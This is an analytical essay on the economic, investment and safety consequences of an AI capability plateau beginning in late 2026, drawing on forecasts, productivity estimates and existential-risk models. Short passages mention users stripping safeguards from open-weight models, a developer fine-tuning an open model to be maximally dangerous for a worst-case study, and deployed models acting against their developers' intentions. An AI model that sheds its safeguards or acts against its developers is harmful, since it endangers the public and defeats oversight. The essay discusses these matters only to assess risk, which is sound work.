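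Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since long before his article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks do well on problems resembling their training data and badly on others. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is hard to explain on that view, because nobody had proved the theorem before and so the training data contained no proof of it. Marcus could reasonably answer that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check millions of attempts and discard the bad ones.

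These arguments are stronger together than any of them is alone. Where success can't be checked automatically, as in managing people or judging the quality of a piece of work, AI has to learn from real experience, which accumulates slowly. General ability would then level off below AGI even as AI kept proving new theorems. Epoch's office tests fit this account quite well, but the freelance results and the speed at which Epoch's own scores have risen fit it badly. The sceptics are probably right that tasks without automatic checks are the hardest for AI, but the evidence that progress on them will stop is weak.

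### What forecasters expect

Few forecasters have been asked directly whether AI will plateau. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), comes close. It resolves in 2050. In November 2025 its 245 forecasters gave 30.6% to "Futurama", in which AI transforms civilisation for the better without superintelligence taking over, 24.4% to "AI-Dystopia" and 19% to "Singularia", a superintelligent utopia. That left at most 26% for "AI-Fizzle", in which progress stalls, and the extinction scenario combined.

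For its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (March 2025), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 76% said unlikely or very unlikely. They could equally have expected new approaches to arrive, although people often cite the result as a prediction that AI will stall. Large-scale reinforcement learning was arguably already a new approach.

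In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel which of three descriptions would best match AI in 2030. On average, the experts gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform anything, and 23% to rapid progress. AI in late 2026 already does some things beyond what the slow-progress description suggests, so the 28% is presumably too high now.

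In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the writer Scott Alexander defines AGI as "AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives several reasons it could arrive later: AI progress could stall, improvement could be harder near the top of the human range, where there is less training data, notes and scratchpads could prove a poor substitute for real memory, and a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress more than he expects. For dates after 2045, he mostly cites the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

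The remaining 25% includes worlds in which AI improves every year but still has some way to go in 2045, and worlds in which governments stop it, so the chance of a ceiling lasting 19 years must be a good deal smaller. Jaffe and Sherburn's data would point the opposite way from Alexander's doubts. When they put their trend into a published forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, although they call the substitution naive.

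### A short, a long and a permanent plateau

A plateau at exactly the level of December 2026 is very unlikely. OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the level of publicly available AI would rise even if all research stopped today. A plausible plateau would start a little later, at a somewhat higher level.

There is around a 10 to 15% chance of a short plateau that begins before 2032 and lasts perhaps two to five years. The most likely cause is a financial shock that comes while electricity is scarce and the gains from reinforcement learning are fading. Each of these is quite possible, but they would have to coincide, because AI would still improve at more than half its recent pace if only spending froze. A marked slowdown is considerably more likely than a plateau, and people might not be able to tell the two apart for a year or two.

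The chance of a plateau lasting more than a decade is lower, perhaps 3 to 5%. In that time investors come back, power stations get built, and a large field is unlikely to go without important ideas, especially with AI choosing some of the experiments. The best argument for a long plateau is the sceptics' combined one, that judgement cannot be trained without slow experience of the world. That argument would look much stronger if scores on Epoch's office tasks and the Remote Labor Index stopped rising for two years while scores in mathematics kept climbing.

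The probability of a permanent technical ceiling below AGI seems to be less than 1%. Human brains do all the cognitive work in question on about 20 watts, so no law of physics forbids it. To establish such a ceiling, someone would have to show that brains do something no machine could ever copy, and nobody has. If AGI never comes, it will almost certainly be because people prevented it or civilisation lost the ability to build it.

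## What the economy would gain and lose if AI stopped improving

If AI stopped improving this winter, its effect on the economy would keep growing for years. Diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through firms, public services and daily life, is slow, and most organisations have barely begun to use the models they can already buy. The losses would come sooner, because investors have paid for AI far better than today's and would realise within a year or two that they had paid too much.

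### Electricity took forty years

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in Manhattan in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and that they supplied about half by 1920. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, which saved some fuel. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and use cheaper single-storey buildings. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

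Personal computers took less time. IBM brought out its PC in 1981, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity is usually measured by total factor productivity (TFP), which compares output with all the labour and capital used to produce it. American TFP grew 1.6% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 0.7% a year from 2015 to 2024, according to Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025).

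Motors and computers both got better and cheaper as they spread, so neither case shows exactly how much the economy would gain from a technology that had stopped improving. But much of the factories' gain came from the new layout, and the motors of 1900 would probably have been good enough for that.

AI can spread faster than electricity did, since most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites a Gallup survey in which AI use at work nearly doubled in two years. But giving employees a chatbot without reorganizing their work is a lot like replacing a factory's steam engine with one big electric motor and leaving the rest of the factory unchanged. If AI drafts an insurance decision in a minute but the draft waits three days for a manager's signature, the customer gains almost nothing until the insurer changes who signs.

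People also get better at using the same model. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that experienced users bring Claude, the company's model, higher-value tasks and succeed with them more often. Some of this may be selection, because people who get poor results tend to give up. AI also has plenty of room to spread between countries. A country with 1% higher income per person has about 0.7% more Claude use per person (Anthropic, 2026).

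A plateau could even make adoption easier. A firm that spends two years building its procedures around one model now risks that the next model will make them obsolete, so some firms sensibly wait.

Even so, productivity statistics might look bad at first. Firms spend money on retraining staff and redesigning processes, but national accounts mostly don't count this as investment, so inputs seem to rise while output stays flat, and the gains show up later. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), one economist gave this reason for expecting a delayed productivity boom by 2050, even with slow AI progress.

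### How economists estimate the gain

Economists usually start from a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task makes up 2% of all costs in the economy and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with about 0.2% fewer resources. Adding up such savings over every task gives the gain in TFP:

TFP gain ≈ E × A × S × L

E is the share of the economy's tasks that AI could help with. A is the fraction of those tasks for which firms find AI worth using within the period, S is the average saving in labour cost, and L is labour's share of the total cost.

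Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known use of the formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He put E at about 20%, A at 23%, S at 27% and L at 0.57. Their product is a productivity gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise somewhat more, because higher productivity attracts investment. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes 1.25% over ten years as the midpoint of Acemoglu's GDP estimates and compares it with a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7%.

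Acemoglu's inputs made sense for the AI of 2024. His adoption rate came from research on computer vision, and his cost saving came from early trials of chatbots in writing and customer service. Two of his inputs, E and S, now look low. The ratings he used for E, by Eloundou and colleagues, put 47% to 56% of American work tasks within reach once developers build suitable software around the models, which they have since done for many tasks. For S, Anthropic lists four controlled trials with time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, an average of 34%, and another in which AI slowed people down. Rows two to four below use newer but only illustrative inputs, with L still at 0.57.

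| Case | E | A | S | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Wider reach, same adoption | 50% | 23% | 34% | 2.2% | 0.2 |
| Wider reach, half of it adopted | 50% | 50% | 34% | 4.8% | 0.5 |
| The same, with larger savings | 50% | 50% | 50% | 7.1% | 0.7 |

Adoption makes the largest difference among the newer cases and is also the input that depends least on whether AI improves. Other economists' results are similar. Karger and colleagues cite one estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year and another of 0.5 to 1.3.

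### Anthropic's higher estimate

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated how much AI would raise productivity over ten years if its capability stayed fixed, as it would in a plateau. Claude read 100,000 conversations with its users and judged how long each task would have taken a professional without help and how long it took with AI. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The researchers then weighted each task by its share of American wages and assumed no gain on tasks missing from the sample. They estimated that if the whole economy adopted these models over a decade, labour productivity (output per hour of work) would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster and TFP 1.1 points faster.

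That is about 15 times Acemoglu's figure. Part of the gap comes from universal adoption, and part comes from having Claude estimate the savings on tasks that people had chosen to bring to it. Those estimates could not include the time people later spent checking and correcting the work.

The growth estimate also depends on how Anthropic measures time savings. It uses the logarithm of time without AI divided by time with it, which is 0.31 for a 27% saving, close to the saving itself, but 1.61 for an 80% saving, or twice the saving itself. Using the logarithm amounts to assuming that when a task gets five times faster, people do much more of it. Growth of 1.8% a year adds up to 0.18 over ten years, and dividing that by 1.61 implies that AI speeds up about 11% of all paid work. If the economy instead needs only a fixed amount of each task, AI would free 80% of that 11%, or about 9% of working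 time, and productivity would grow by roughly 0.9 points a year. Half of the estimate therefore depends on whether the slow tasks limit the gains from the fast ones.

They often do. A home inspector can write the report faster with AI but still has to drive to the house.

Anthropic soon lowered the figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks on which Claude fails, and lowered it further to account for bottlenecks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. In Anthropic's January data, Claude judged that it had succeeded at 67% of tasks in its chat app and 49% of tasks that came through other companies' software.

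The newer models of late 2026 fail less often, so these corrections are probably too large for a plateau that starts now. But universal adoption within ten years would be faster than the adoption of electricity or computers. It seems reasonable to guess that today's AI could still add about half a percentage point to annual growth for a decade, leaving the economy about 5% larger than it would otherwise have been.

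### What economists expect if progress is slow

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues also asked 69 economists to forecast American growth if AI progresses slowly and is a capable assistant in 2030. In this scenario, AI writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. AI is already near that level, so the forecasts roughly show what the economists expect if it stops improving.

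| Economists' median forecast | Slow progress, 2030 | Slow progress, 2050 | All things considered, 2030 | All things considered, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP growth a year | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 61.5% | 59.2% | 61.0% | 58.3% |

Growth of 2.0% is about what most official and private forecasters already expected for the late 2020s, but it is higher than the paper's two official forecasts for the late 2040s, 1.3% and 1.6%. So the economists seem to think slow AI would add little to growth by 2030 and more by 2050, as one would expect if AI takes decades to spread through the economy.

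Compounded over 25 years, half a point less annual growth would leave the economy about 11% smaller in the slow case than in the economists' overall forecast. Karger and colleagues put American GDP in 2050 at $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast, so the loss would be around $5 trillion that year. If AI progressed rapidly instead, GDP would reach $54.7 trillion.

These numbers are uncertain. The scenario specifies AI's abilities only for 2030, so respondents could assume that progress picks up again afterwards. A world with slow AI might also have had a financial crash or a trade war, which would account for some of the lower growth. The economists allowed for ageing, politics and shortages of every kind, which Hulten's formula leaves out. This is probably the main reason their forecasts look so much gloomier than Anthropic's.

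### Jobs and wages

Existing AI mostly affects office work. In Anthropic's estimate, software developers account for 19% of the total productivity gain, followed by managers, market researchers, customer service staff and secondary school teachers. Restaurants, construction and the hands-on parts of healthcare account for very little of it.

Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI can still keep them if demand grows enough. Suppose a bookkeeper spends half the week on tasks that AI makes five times faster. A week's work now takes 0.6 of a week (0.5 for the other tasks plus 0.1 for the faster ones). If clients want no more bookkeeping than before, the firm needs 40% fewer hours. If lower prices bring in 67% more business, it keeps everyone. Demand for some services grows like that when they get cheaper, and software may well be one of them, though tax returns almost certainly are not.

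The effect on wages depends on which part of a job AI takes over. If AI does the routine part of bookkeeping, a bookkeeper can spend the week on difficult cases that few people can handle, and ask for more money. Pay falls if AI does the difficult part, because more people can do what is left. A translation agency that uses AI for first drafts can pay its translators the lower rate for proofreading, even when correcting a bad draft takes nearly as long as starting afresh. If AI stopped improving, people would still do the work that needs judgement, which should favour experienced staff.

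Early data fit this pattern but don't confirm it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose work Karger and colleagues summarise, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Wages in those occupations rose, which would happen if firms were keeping fewer but more experienced people. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something other than AI, such as weaker demand for technology workers generally, may explain at least part of the decline.

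A firm that has stopped hiring juniors may have assumed that AI would be doing the senior work by the time today's seniors retire. If AI stays at its present level, the firm would still need people with ten years' experience and would have trained none.

The Government Office for Science expects displaced workers in its Slow Burn scenario to find other jobs, but often at much lower pay. One possible remedy is wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a worse-paid one. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that an American wage insurance scheme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised total earnings by over $18,000, at no net cost to the government.

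A plateau would also spare many jobs. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect 55.0% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, against 59.2% if it progresses slowly. The difference is about 10 million people. The share today is 62%, and most of the decline in the slow case would come from ageing and other trends largely unrelated to AI.

### What happens to the investment

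The largest technology companies made much of their $3 trillion in spending commitments because they expected AI to become more capable and customers to pay more for it. If AI stopped improving, the losses would probably spread in stages.

Share prices would fall first. In a simple formula, a company's value is next year's profit divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors require and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow. With r at 10% and g at 7%, the company is worth 33 times its profit. If investors lower g to 5%, its value falls 40%, to 20 times its profit, even though it earns the same as before.

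Developers would cancel building plans, and suppliers of chips, turbines and construction would lose orders. Lenders would then take losses. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion, $7 billion of it borrowed, and its owner can no longer find tenants at the old rent. If it sells for $5 billion, the shareholders lose all $3 billion they invested and the lenders lose $2 billion, or 29% of the loan. Banks, insurers and pension funds that hold such loans would have less to lend to everyone else, and households that feel poorer would spend less.

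The largest published estimate comes from Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund. In *The Economist* in October 2025, she calculated that a share crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households over $20 trillion and foreign investors over $15 trillion, and could take about two percentage points off American growth. Her figures cover a fall in the whole stock market, so they are closer to a worst case than to the cost of a disappointing year for AI. A loss of 2% of GDP would cancel about four years of gains from diffusion, if diffusion adds half a point a year.

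The Government Office for Science imagines something milder. In its Slow Burn scenario, the market falls in 2028, credit and business investment shrink, and many start-ups collapse. British growth slows without a recession, and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. In its Open Frontier scenario, the market crashes because businesses find that free, downloadable models are good enough, and the leading developers lose the customers who justified their valuations. Such a crash could happen without a plateau in capability, but a plateau would make it much more likely. If the best model is no better than it was two years ago, competitors have had time to catch up, and its developer can charge little extra for it.

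"A Bright Winter" is the gentler ending of CFG's Plateau scenario in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). After investors flee, start-ups turn to consulting or quietly close, and only the biggest companies survive comfortably. Investors cautiously return during 2028.

Neither organisation modelled the crash, so these are informed scenarios rather than estimates. The British one seems a little too mild, given how much companies now borrow to pay for construction. Only a shallow American recession followed the dot-com crash of 2000, but shareholders rather than lenders took most of those losses.

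If AI stopped improving, the data centres would still be there. After the dot-com bust, buyers bought fibre-optic networks for a fraction of what they had cost to lay, and cheap bandwidth later helped video streaming and cloud computing grow. Something similar could happen with AI. If chips and buildings make up 80% of the cost of computing and a new owner buys them at half price, that owner can sell computing for 40% less and still break even. Developers would also need fewer chips for training, which would leave more for running the models people already use.

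But fibre lasts for decades, whereas AI chips wear out or become uneconomic after perhaps five or six years. The bargain would not last long unless users paid enough to replace the chips. Buildings and grid connections would last much longer and could serve other purposes.

### Too little trust in AI, or too much

The plateau scenarios differ most in how people live with AI that is useful but unreliable. In Slow Burn, people are wary of it. Employers limit what AI may do without supervision, populist parties campaign against it, and hospitals, schools and courts hold back from using it. The Government Office for Science compares the possible long-run result to the modest legacy of information technology in the 1990s. In A Bright Winter, by Özcan and colleagues, the slower pace gives people time to adjust. Doctors learn to cross-check AI recommendations, and small models tailored to local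 languages and communities flourish.

A short story published online in 2025 by a sceptic of AI hype describes the opposite problem, a society that trusts mediocre AI far too much. A corporation buys an architecture firm, fires 99% of the architects and lets a property developer design a block of flats by chatting to a program. The building has no boiler room, overheats in summer and is inaccessible to wheelchair users. The developer still earns more than he would have with real architects, because investors are covering the corporation's losses, while the tenants have to live with the defects. The same happens in other professions until too few experts remain to correct the mistakes, and the story ends in an accidental nuclear war. Its author considers the scenario very unlikely and wrote it to illustrate present-day trends.

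Evidence supports several features of these scenarios. AI use is concentrated in digital work, as in Slow Burn. In Anthropic's data, computing and mathematics account for 36% of tasks in the chat app and 52% of those that reach Claude through other software. Public opposition is also real, as the American votes against data centres in November showed. Prices are already falling, and capable small models already exist.

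There is also evidence that organisations use AI for jobs it cannot do. Lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot invented. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, planned to replace its helpline with a chatbot, but withdrew the chatbot after it gave users weight-loss advice. These cases support the beginning of the story better than its ending, because someone noticed the mistake and stopped it. Bad architecture is harder to catch, since its flaws may take years to show and the person who chose the cheap design does not have to live there. The danger is probably greatest in services like architecture, where buyers cannot judge quality or someone else suffers the consequences.

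The evidence that AI makes people worse at thinking is weaker. Michael Gerlich found in *AI Tools in Society* (2025) that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. The British and CFG scenarios also include AI companions that many people come to depend on. Companions do have devoted users, but the claim that a generation will lose its resilience or interest in human friendship is still speculation.

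The short story and the two think-pieces also make opposite assumptions about investors. The story's corporation can undercut competent architects only because investors keep covering its losses, believing the AI will soon improve. In Slow Burn and A Bright Winter, investors have lost that belief. A crash would therefore end the subsidy that keeps the worst products cheap, although firms could still sell bad AI wherever it costs less than employing a person. Overuse of mediocre AI is most likely after progress has stopped but before investors notice.

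## What dangers would remain if AI stopped improving

If AI stopped improving, some people would lose jobs or savings, and everyone would still live with the dangers of existing technology. Background risk is danger that accumulates as long as the world stays as it is. Nuclear arsenals are the usual example, because each year they exist brings another chance of war. Transition risk is danger the world faces once, when it passes into a new condition, such as a world with superintelligence.

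In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) applies this distinction to AI. A model in use adds to background risk, because it could act against its developers' intentions in any month it is running. Training a stronger model is a transition risk, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Pausing development stops the danger from new models while the pause lasts, but the danger from existing models continues.

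Even a small background risk adds up. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is h each year, the chance of one within n years is

1 − (1 − h)^n

With h at 0.2%, this comes to 2% over a decade, 18% over a century and 86% over a thousand years.

Nobody knows the yearly level of existential risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) puts it at about 0.1%, following the climate economist Nicholas Stern, which implies 9.5% a century. Natural events contribute almost none of this. The paper cites an estimate, based on past natural disasters and the survival of other mammals, that the yearly risk from natural events is below one in 870,000.

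In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. He gave AI one in ten, and his figures for everything else combine to about 9%, or 0.09% a year. Most of that 9% comes from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, which both depend partly on future inventions. He gave nuclear war and climate change only about one in a thousand each. So if all technology froze today, background risk might be well below 0.1% a year. These figures are informed guesses, though, and can't be checked against past cases because humanity has never gone extinct.

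### Open models would catch up

Developers run the best AI models on their own computers, so they can refuse dangerous requests and ban users. Some other developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and nobody can recall a model after its release.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far open models trail the best closed ones in cyberattack skills. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open model published by Moonshot AI in November with an Anthropic model from June. The two models did about equally well on three simulated networks with fairly strong defences, and neither could finish AISI's hardest network.

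The gap between open-weight models and the leading models varies with the test. Barry finds a gap of six to seven months for cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Epoch AI finds one of four months for general capability. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, which are harder for developers to train for.

If the best closed models stopped improving this winter, open models would probably match them during 2027. That assumes someone keeps publishing strong open models, and a company or its government could decide to end that. The same abilities would also get cheaper to use. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing by 40% a year, running a given model in ten years will cost about 3.5% of what it does now.

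A plateau would therefore be more dangerous at first than the present, but not more dangerous than continued progress. If AI kept improving, the abilities of today's best models would still spread, and stronger models would follow.

### Misuse that needs no further progress

Cyberattack is the clearest example of a danger that would remain. In October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) describes it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. But he takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now patching software. He expects the number of reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

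Biological misuse could kill far more people. Attackers need materials and equipment as well as knowledge, and they must avoid detection, which helps explain why such attacks are so rare. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and co-wrote *Five Worlds of AI*, thinks that lack of knowledge holds attackers back more with biological weapons than with chemical or nuclear ones (*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, 2026). A model that refuses to help therefore does some good, but he regards refusals mainly as a way to gain time, since open models keep improving.

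For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI trained its own open model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that was below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. Open models have improved so much since then that this finding is not very reassuring now.

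Barak also worries about governments using AI against their opponents. A regime needs officials to carry out its orders, and some of them leak, object or resign, which AI systems might not do. Searching millions of messages for signs of dissent is the kind of well-specified task AI already does well, so a plateau would give little protection against it. Most surveillance laws predate these abilities, and courts and parliaments have been slower than governments to adopt AI.

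Most misuse of this kind would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Hackers can shut hospitals and steal fortunes, but to threaten humanity's survival they would have to set off something larger, such as a nuclear war. An engineered pandemic or a worldwide tyranny could be an existential catastrophe, but AI at its present level probably would not be enough to make either one permanent or complete.

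### What defenders could do with the time

In cybersecurity, a plateau would probably help defenders more than attackers after the first year or two. A model of fixed ability can find only so many flaws in a given program. If defenders fix a tenth of those that remain each month, 28% are left after a year and 8% after two, assuming programmers don't add new ones. While AI keeps improving, each new model can find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders have more to fix.

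Barak cites the typesetting program TeX to show that patience can nearly rid software of bugs. Donald Knuth froze its features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since. Most companies prefer selling new features to fixing bugs, because customers bear much of the cost of bad security. AI makes both cheaper. It can also install patches and watch for intruders at organisations that cannot afford security staff, and it may eventually help programmers prove mathematically that important software works as intended.

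Defenders already have specialised tools such as *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026. It finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes, and OpenAI is expanding access for defenders it trusts. If AI stopped improving, open models would catch up and these defenders' head start would shrink. They would need to use that time well, but a small hospital may take years to install a patch that a bank installs overnight.

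Biological threats would be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because protecting people from a new virus is much harder than patching software. Governments would have to monitor for new viruses, stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare to make vaccines quickly. These measures would be worth taking for natural pandemics alone, but governments might not take them during a plateau. Barak compares the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow one to climate change and doubts that extra time automatically leads to useful preparation.

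Alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would also benefit from a plateau, because they could study one model for years instead of months. It is hard to say how much this would achieve. In a scenario that Gan builds on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger from its models every 2.9 months. But nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way. If the true figure were 29 months, a two-year pause would be too short to halve the danger even once. Methods that work on present models may also fail on stronger ones.

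A plateau could also calm relations between states. One of Barak's scenarios ends with a country attacking first because it believes its lead in AI is large but temporary. The temptation to attack would be weaker if both sides believed neither could pull ahead. But if the plateau were deliberate, they might suspect each other of cheating, and inspections intrusive enough to resolve those suspicions could concentrate power in whoever ran them.

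Background risk would probably rise for a year or two while frontier abilities spread, then fall slowly as defences improved. This is a fairly confident guess for cybersecurity and a weak one for biology.

### Aschenbrenner's case against stopping

Some economists and philosophers think stopping is more dangerous than this suggests. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *The Risks of Stagnation* that humanity may be living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when people know how to destroy themselves but are not yet rich or careful enough to prevent it. If technology stopped advancing now, he wrote, "we would simply stagnate at this high level of risk", and a nuclear war or an environmental disaster would eventually end civilisation.

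He proposes economic growth as the remedy. Poor people have to spend almost everything on food and shelter. As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), he concludes that faster growth may raise risk at first but makes it start falling sooner.

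Some evidence suggests that spending follows this pattern. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions that health care's share of spending has risen sharply and that research on alternative energy has grown quickly. Both trends fit the theory, but people buy health care for themselves, while protection against extinction benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it.

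### How the model works

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a simple case in which yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. For each level, they multiply the yearly risk by the number of years the world spends there. If X is the sum of these products, the chance that civilisation survives is e^(−X).

Suppose the world must go through 50 years with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe and then 50 years at 0.3%, after which it is safe. The yearly risks add up to 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, which gives an 18% chance of catastrophe overall. If progress goes twice as fast, the world spends half as long in each stage, and the chance falls to about 10%. If progress stops at the start of the second stage, the chance reaches 95% after another thousand years and keeps rising towards certainty.

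This example simply assumes a safe future, so the economists add a reason to expect one. They let A stand for how much society could consume with its technology, and x for the share that it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous products. The yearly risk is

h = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, α is how strongly technology raises risk, and β is how strongly sacrifices lower it. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything, risk doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level instead, x halves, which divides risk by four, so overall it falls by half. Safety spending can therefore outrun the dangers of new technology only if β is larger than α.

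People must also want to make the sacrifice. Whether they do depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. The simulation sets γ to 1.5, which means that doubling someone's consumption cuts the value to them of a further pound by almost two thirds. Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

The simulation starts from a present risk of 0.1% a year and growth of 2%. Risk climbs for about 25 years, peaks and then declines, as pollution often does in countries that get rich. The model's formula for the long-run rate of decline gives 0.4% a year, so risk takes about 170 years to halve, and the chance of surviving for good is only 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

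### When faster growth lowers total risk

The result changes if the danger comes from making new discoveries rather than from living with old ones. Doubling the pace of progress means twice as many risky experiments each year, for half as many years. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, total risk stays the same. Total risk rises if experiments are more dangerous when many happen together. Better safety policy may offset this, particularly where one measure, such as testing wastewater for viruses, protects against many experiments.

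| Source of danger | Effect of faster growth on total risk | Effect of a permanent stop |
|---|---|---|
| Existing technology, with a safe future ahead | Lowers it | Makes catastrophe certain eventually |
| Existing technology, with no safe future | None | None, since catastrophe is certain either way |
| New discoveries, each with a fixed risk | None directly | Lowers it |
| New discoveries that are more dangerous in quick succession | Raises it, unless safety policy compensates | Lowers it |
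| Existing technology, with protection that improves at its own pace | Can raise it | Can lower it |

The last row matters most for an AI plateau. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include an example in which safety measures improve every year whatever happens to technology. Faster progress then only adds danger before the protection arrives. If technology stopped, safety measures would still improve, so total risk would stay finite and civilisation could survive. An AI plateau could be like this if people kept patching software and preparing for pandemics.

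An AI plateau is also much milder than the stagnation in the model. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected American growth of 2.0% a year if AI progressed slowly, the same rate as in the simulation. If AI stalled, the world would therefore stay roughly on the model's normal path, where risk eventually declines, rather than the path where catastrophe is certain.

The latest version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) reaches a stronger conclusion about technological growth in general, finding that the rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, treats this as a case against almost any kind of pause. *AI acceleration*, a 2025 article in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, uses the 2024 version to suggest that slowing AI may be the biggest risk.

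Neither conclusion follows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up every technology equally, and they accept that encouraging vaccines while discouraging methods of engineering viruses may lower risk more. They also write that their paper "is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies", and regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world safer in their model.

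### Thorstad's doubts

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks why anyone should expect the time of perils to end. He observes that people usually think risk is high because new technology is powerful. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise.

The length of the dangerous period also matters a lot. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten and about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. Humanity can have a very long future only if the risk falls almost to zero and stays there. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or international unity would achieve this. For example, a united world would have more reason to protect everyone, but it would have less than seven times as many people to protect as the government of India or China, since each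 country already has over 15% of humanity.

He considers Aschenbrenner's economic argument one of the best for the time of perils but has several objections to the original model, in which consumption creates risk. Burning more fuel makes climate change worse, but the danger from AI or engineered viruses comes from knowledge, and consuming less would not necessarily make people safer from it. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

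The later model partly addresses this, because risk in it depends directly on the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the model withstands Thorstad's criticism of their earlier draft. But it still assumes that sacrifices reduce risk faster than technology raises it. If β were no larger than α, growth could not prevent a catastrophe, however much people spent. Aschenbrenner likewise allowed in his original paper that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if the returns to research diminished quickly. No one has measured β for existential risks, and it may differ greatly between, say, pandemics and AI.

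Thorstad's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the model assumes society spends the right amount on safety by its own standards. Real governments spend too little, since each country bears the full cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit, and politicians want results before the next election. Rivalry makes this worse. A commenter in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of conquest, no matter how rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

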